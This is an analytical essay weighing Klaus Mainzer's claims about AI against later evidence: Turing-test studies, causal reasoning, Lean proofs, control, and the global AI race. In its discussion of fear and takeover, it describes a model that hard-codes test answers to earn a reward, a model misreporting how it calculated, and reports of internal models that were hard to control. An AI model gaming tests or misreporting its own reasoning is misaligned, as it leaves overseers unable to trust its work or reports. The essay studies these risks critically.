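For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa 3.1 reached 56 per cent with the same instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate was only 36 per cent. GPT-4o, also without a persona, was taken for the human 21 per cent of the time, about as often as ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, at 23 per cent.

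GPT-4o came out more than a year after Mainzer's talk, so the ChatGPT he described would probably not have passed a Turing test. In other experiments of this kind, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier paper by Jones and Bergen, used an easier version with only one conversation partner, and participants judged GPT-4 with a persona to be human 54 per cent of the time. The editors of *vorgänge* interviewed ChatGPT in *Zwischen Falschinformation, menschenrechtlichen Problemen und kreativer Denkleistung* and thought it would have failed because its answers were so general and evasive.

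Mainzer probably meant, more loosely, that educated readers could not tell ChatGPT's texts from human ones, and he had a point about many individual texts. But as a statement about the test itself, his claim was about two years early. He overestimated ChatGPT's conversational ability, although he underestimated its ability in mathematics.

The test is also a weaker measure of reasoning than one might expect. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and examined knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some correctly picked the human because that person did not know something an AI should have known, so to pass, a machine must hide part of its ability.

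### Causes and correlations

Mainzer has held up best on causality. He argues that statistical learning without causal knowledge of the field is blind, however much data and computing power it has. He traces the dispute to the eighteenth century, when David Hume held that people experience only impressions, such as lightning and then thunder, and connect them by habit. Immanuel Kant replied that the mind contributes the concept of cause, with which it forms hypotheses that experiments can test. Mainzer thinks machine learning can only form associations of the kind Hume described. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose theory distinguishes what one can predict by observing from what would happen if one intervened.

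A made-up example with a drug shows the difference. Suppose doctors treat 200 patients, 100 of them severely ill. They give the drug to 80 of the severe cases, of whom 40 per cent die, and to 20 of the mild ones, of whom 5 per cent die. Of the patients who do not get it, 50 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones die. That makes 33 deaths among the 100 patients with the drug and 18 among the 100 without it, so the drug looks harmful even though it lowers the death rate in both groups. If all 200 received it, 45 would die, and if nobody did, 60 would. Records of a million more such patients would only make the misleading figures more precise. Correcting them requires either knowing that severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, or assigning the drug at random.

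Mainzer's thesis is therefore right about data that come from observation alone. But a chatbot's training texts also include textbooks, reports of experiments and doctors' remarks that a drug goes mainly to the sickest patients. AI agents can also intervene, for instance by changing one line of a program to see whether an error disappears. Kant's argument concerns what causal knowledge requires, not whether a trained network can acquire it.

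Early tests fit this distinction. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, asked models which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. The best method was right 97 per cent of the time, but a model can get such answers from its training text. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, removed that help by describing correlations between abstract variables, and seventeen models did little better than chance. Extra training improved the scores, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

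These results support Mainzer's view of the chatbots of 2023, but they do not cover models trained on checkable answers. Puzzles like Jin's have definite solutions, so this training may well have helped models solve them. Causal questions in medicine or economics are harder to grade automatically, and whether the training helps with those remains an open question.

### Rules and networks together

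In January 2016 Mainzer told Lenzen that AI's rule-based and brain-like techniques were growing together, "like a candle burning at both ends". He was describing the present, but his remark implied that the trend would continue. AlphaGo fitted that trend two months later, combining neural networks that suggested moves with a conventional search that tried them out. The first ChatGPT did not, since it was a neural network with no separate component for logic. Later language models brought the two techniques together again, by writing and running programs in chatbots and by working with proof assistants in mathematics.

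Mainzer had explicitly recommended proof assistants, which he wanted developers to combine with machine learning and causal learning. He argued that tests can miss errors, whereas formal verification can exclude them in principle. Combining machine learning with proof assistants is now common in mathematics. A language model proposes a proof in a formal language, and software such as Lean accepts it or shows where a step fails, so the model can repair that step. For VP ≠ VNP, Faisal (2026) counts 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines in Anthropic's Lean version in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Mainzer deserves credit for good advice, although nothing suggests that the companies took it from him.

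Mainzer wanted to use the method to verify the neural network itself, including the causal processes inside it. The later systems used it more narrowly, because Lean checks only the proof that a network produces and leaves the network as opaque as before. A checked proof also doesn't give people insight by itself. When OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, some of them with Lean certificates, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

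### Can anyone test whether it thinks?

When Mainzer writes that logical thinking is alien to ChatGPT, he may mean that it will fail at tasks that need logic, a claim that later systems have refuted. He may also mean that it succeeds only by matching familiar patterns, which researchers can test by altering familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. These errors look like pattern matching, at least in the models of 2024.

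In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, so the model was calculating rather than looking up a stored sentence. But when asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. Mainzer and Kahle suggested a stricter version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator follows an answer with the question "Why?". A model can now reply to that question fluently and plausibly but misreport how it reached its answer, although people also do this.

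If thinking requires conscious understanding, neither exam results nor a map of the network would show whether a machine thinks, and no prediction follows from the claim that it doesn't. Mainzer's own theory does not depend on that claim. By his working definition, a machine that proves VP ≠ VNP is highly intelligent in mathematics, whether or not it thinks.

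## Takeover, control and the third edition of 2026

A machine can be highly intelligent by Mainzer's working definition and still do only what people want, so his answer to the question in his title depends on control as well as ability. In January 2016 he told Lenzen that people must take their responsibility seriously and keep the algorithms under control before the development "blows up in our faces". Helge Ritter was calmer in the same article and said that people also depend on electricity and still consider it a blessing.

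Mainzer was thinking of how predictable people are, not of rebellious robots. A quantum physicist had explained to him that his behaviour was far easier to predict than an elementary particle's, and he found this frightening. Lenzen describes how companies can use the data behind such predictions. A phone can remind its owner to buy milk only if it records what they do, where they are and whom they talk to. A company that stores these records can then choose which information to show them and which to withhold.

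Mainzer's remedy is Technikgestaltung, the deliberate shaping of technology. In the introduction to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, he wants people to consider what purpose AI should have, and he judges it ethically by its service to society. In *Grenzen der KI*, he ties this service to human dignity and autonomy, which democratic constitutions protect as basic rights. In a lecture abstract, *Rationalität durch Künstliche Intelligenz?*, Mainzer (2024) grants that human intelligence and rationality seem increasingly replaceable, but he still demands that AI prove itself an instrument of responsible action. His answer to the title question of *Künstliche Intelligenz* is that machines take over tasks, while people stay in charge if they design the machines for it. No event can refute this answer, because it has a condition and no date, but one can ask whether designers are able to meet the condition.

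### Black boxes, tests and proofs

Mainzer took up this difficulty in the 2019 edition, where the new chapter on safety starts with neural networks as black boxes. According to the publisher's page for the book, nobody knows exactly what happens inside them. He explains in *Grenzen der KI* that statistical physics can describe how a network with billions of connections tends to behave as a whole, but that it may be impossible to find the local cause of a particular action. He thinks this matters most for responsibility. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer, a supplier or the owner is responsible, and to do that it needs to know what caused the mistake.

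Other researchers confirm the problem. The AI researcher Christian Becker-Asano told the Humboldt Foundation (2022) that a snapshot of a network at the moment of an error shows only a mass of data. Daniel Rückert, who works on medical AI at TUM, added that what worked before may not work after further training. Researchers have since traced how language models do a few small calculations, such as adding 36 and 59, but nobody can trace everything a model does.

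Mainzer's point that tests can miss errors matters most when failures are rare. A system that fails in a fraction p of all cases passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than p therefore takes about 3/p tests without a failure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that it was at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The result would hold only for that version of the software and for the roads and weather in which the cars had driven.

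Formal verification, which Mainzer prefers, covers every case in a defined range. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues used it on networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They checked, for example, whether the network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 neurons, and each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, so their program had to rule out most of them without trying each one.

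Language models are vastly larger, and nobody has a formula for "does not deceive the user", whereas engineers can write the rule about the right turn as a formula. Mainzer's recommendation is therefore sound for small components in cars or aircraft, but it cannot yet be applied to the models that raise fears of a takeover. In the foreword to the English translation, Mainzer also calls for certification, which he regards as a chance to improve AI and not a threat to innovation. He was then working on a roadmap for it with the German economics ministry and the standards institute DIN. A certificate for a large language model would have to rest mostly on tests, which have the gaps he describes.

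### Does understanding the mathematics remove the fear?

In December 2023 Mainzer said that whoever understands the mathematics no longer fears this AI, and that the problem lies in how people use it. His reasoning seems to rest on his view of ChatGPT as a machine that recombines patterns. A calculation has no wishes, so someone who knows how a chatbot works will not suspect hostile intent behind its fluent sentences. The remaining dangers come from people, for example when they spread a chatbot's false statements or trust an answer they should have checked.

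This is a reasonable reply to people who took ChatGPT for a conscious being. But the mathematics of training is very general. A program measures the network's error L and replaces its weights w with w − η∇L(w), moving every weight a small step (of a size set by η) in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The same formula can train a translator, a chess player or a network that writes malicious code. What the finished network does depends on the data and on the billions of numbers that training produces, which nobody can deduce from the formula.

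Knowing exactly what the training rewards does not help either. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a program it writes passes three tests for sorting lists. One program sorts any list, while another just stores the three expected answers. Both earn the same reward, and training reinforces whichever habit produced the program. The difference appears only when someone tries a fourth list. A person could understand every step of this training and still not know which habit the model had learned.

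Mainzer's black-box argument leads to the same conclusion. In *Grenzen der KI*, which goes back to a conference nine months before his remark about fear, he writes that machine learning works but that we cannot understand and control in detail what happens in the networks. The two statements are compatible if he meant only the fear of a machine with a will of its own. But people can also lose control of a system that has no will. Lenzen's article gives the example of the flash crash, in which share prices fall by several per cent in a very short time for no apparent reason. The financial mathematician Ulrich Horst explains there that the programmers of trading algorithms all think alike, so their programs sometimes do the same thing at once and amplify the price movement. This can happen even though the programmers know the mathematics and nobody misuses the algorithms.

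Mainzer's remark was wrong about experts when he made it. *Wir verstehen nicht mehr, wie die Systeme funktionieren* ("We no longer understand how the systems work"; Wiegand, 2023) is an interview with the mathematician Edmund Weitz about ChatGPT from May 2023. In the same month Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize the standard training method for neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thought such fears exaggerated. Both men understand the mathematics, so their disagreement cannot be due to one of them not understanding it.

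Mainzer could reply that "how people use it" includes what companies decide to build. His remark would then be true of nearly every danger, but it would no longer be reassuring.

### The third edition

The academy that Mainzer heads announced the third edition of his book on 3 August 2026. According to the publisher's description, which TUM reproduces in German, AI is not only statistical data optimisation but is beginning to explain and decide. This differs noticeably from *Grenzen der KI*, which called ChatGPT "nothing other than a stochastic machine" and said that chatbots lacked logical and causal reasoning and understanding. It also differs from the description of the 2019 edition, which said that machine learning still needed explanation.

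The new wording suggests that Mainzer has revised his view of how far AI has come, but it does not show a change of principle. He never held that AI had to remain purely statistical, and in 2022 he and Reinhard Kahle argued for a hybrid of rules and statistics. "Beginning to explain" may mean that work on this hybrid has begun. If it means that chatbots themselves have started to give real reasons, he has conceded much more. "Decide" is a smaller change, since a car that steered round an obstacle by itself was already deciding something in 2016.

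The publisher's description is also advertising, and Mainzer may not have written it. It contains no retraction of what he wrote about ChatGPT, and it ends with his old theme that people can shape AI to serve them. TUM's chapter list omits the two chapters on safety and responsibility that he added in 2019. The list may be old catalogue data, so it is not evidence that he dropped these subjects.

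### What 2026 adds to the takeover question

Mainzer expected machines to take over one function after another, and by late 2026 they had taken over part of AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models.

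The supposed singularity depends on AI helping to improve AI, but people still choose these tasks and deal with the failures. If agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1/0.54). A tenfold gain would require agents to do 90 per cent. The figures therefore show a growing share of automated work, which fits Mainzer's gradual picture, but not yet a process that runs without people. They do not rule out a singularity either, because the success rate doubled in seven months.

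The evidence on control is more troubling for him. On 24 November Axios (2026) reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Many of these people understand the mathematics as well as anyone does, and they are still afraid. The problems they describe also arise before any customer has used the models. However, the beliefs and internal test results that Axios reported fall far short of a takeover.

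Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went further that month. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (November 2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry, similar to the sorting example, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

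Other specialists expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. These dates conflict with Christiano less than they seem to, because a system could escape control without outdoing top professionals in every such occupation. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs.

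Such forecasts cannot settle whether Mainzer was right, because he set no date and no machine had taken power from people by December 2026. But informed people's forecasts differ by decades, which supports his refusal to name a year. His 2016 warning has still held up better than his 2023 reassurance.

### The contest between social systems

Mainzer also forecast, in the preface to the 2019 edition, that AI would decide the global contest between social systems. In the English foreword he wrote that nations' wealth would depend on their strength in AI, and their way of life on how they judged the technology. He wanted Europe to stand for its moral values as well as for good engineering.

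China's social scoring was Mainzer's prominent example. It opens the 2019 chapter on responsibility, and the description of Mainzer in *Digital Leadership and Artifical Intelligence* lists it as a growing challenge for business and politics. *Social Scoring China* describes the planned system more soberly, as registers of facts such as tax debts, court judgments and traffic offences, which authorities can consult and in which people can have errors corrected. No AI uses these registers to compute a score that leads to reward or punishment, and China has not introduced the system nationwide. A police platform in Xinjiang would have been a better example. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the platform combined data on people's movements, phones and electricity use and flagged some people for investigation.

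Grigorian, Khubbeeva and colleagues, writing for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describe a race in which the United States relies on markets and export controls and China partly on central planning, while Europe's position is open. The United States is ahead. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), ranks Gemini 4 Neon third, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But China leads in models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them.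 No European model leads overall or among downloadable models.

A country can lead in technology without its social system having won, and the systems are less uniform than Mainzer's phrase implies. FEPS (2026), a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, argues that autocrats have allied themselves with technology developers to undermine democracy, and cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas on a creeping takeover of power in the United States. That is a political judgement, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that Americans disagree about the values at stake. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, notes that an appeals court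 upheld this designation while a court in California found a parallel one unconstitutional. Mainzer was right that governments would treat AI as a source of national power. It is still unclear whether AI will decide the contest between the systems, and he gave no criterion for judging who has won.

His advice for Europe was more concrete. In *Zukunft durch nachhaltige Innovation* (2023), he recommended that it distinguish itself through democratic legal certainty and not bet on a single kind of AI. The European Union has at least created the law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

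It is less clear whether the Act provides certainty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk systems, less than a year before they were due to apply. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers companies' internal tests, The Next Web wrote in October 2026. The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December 2026.
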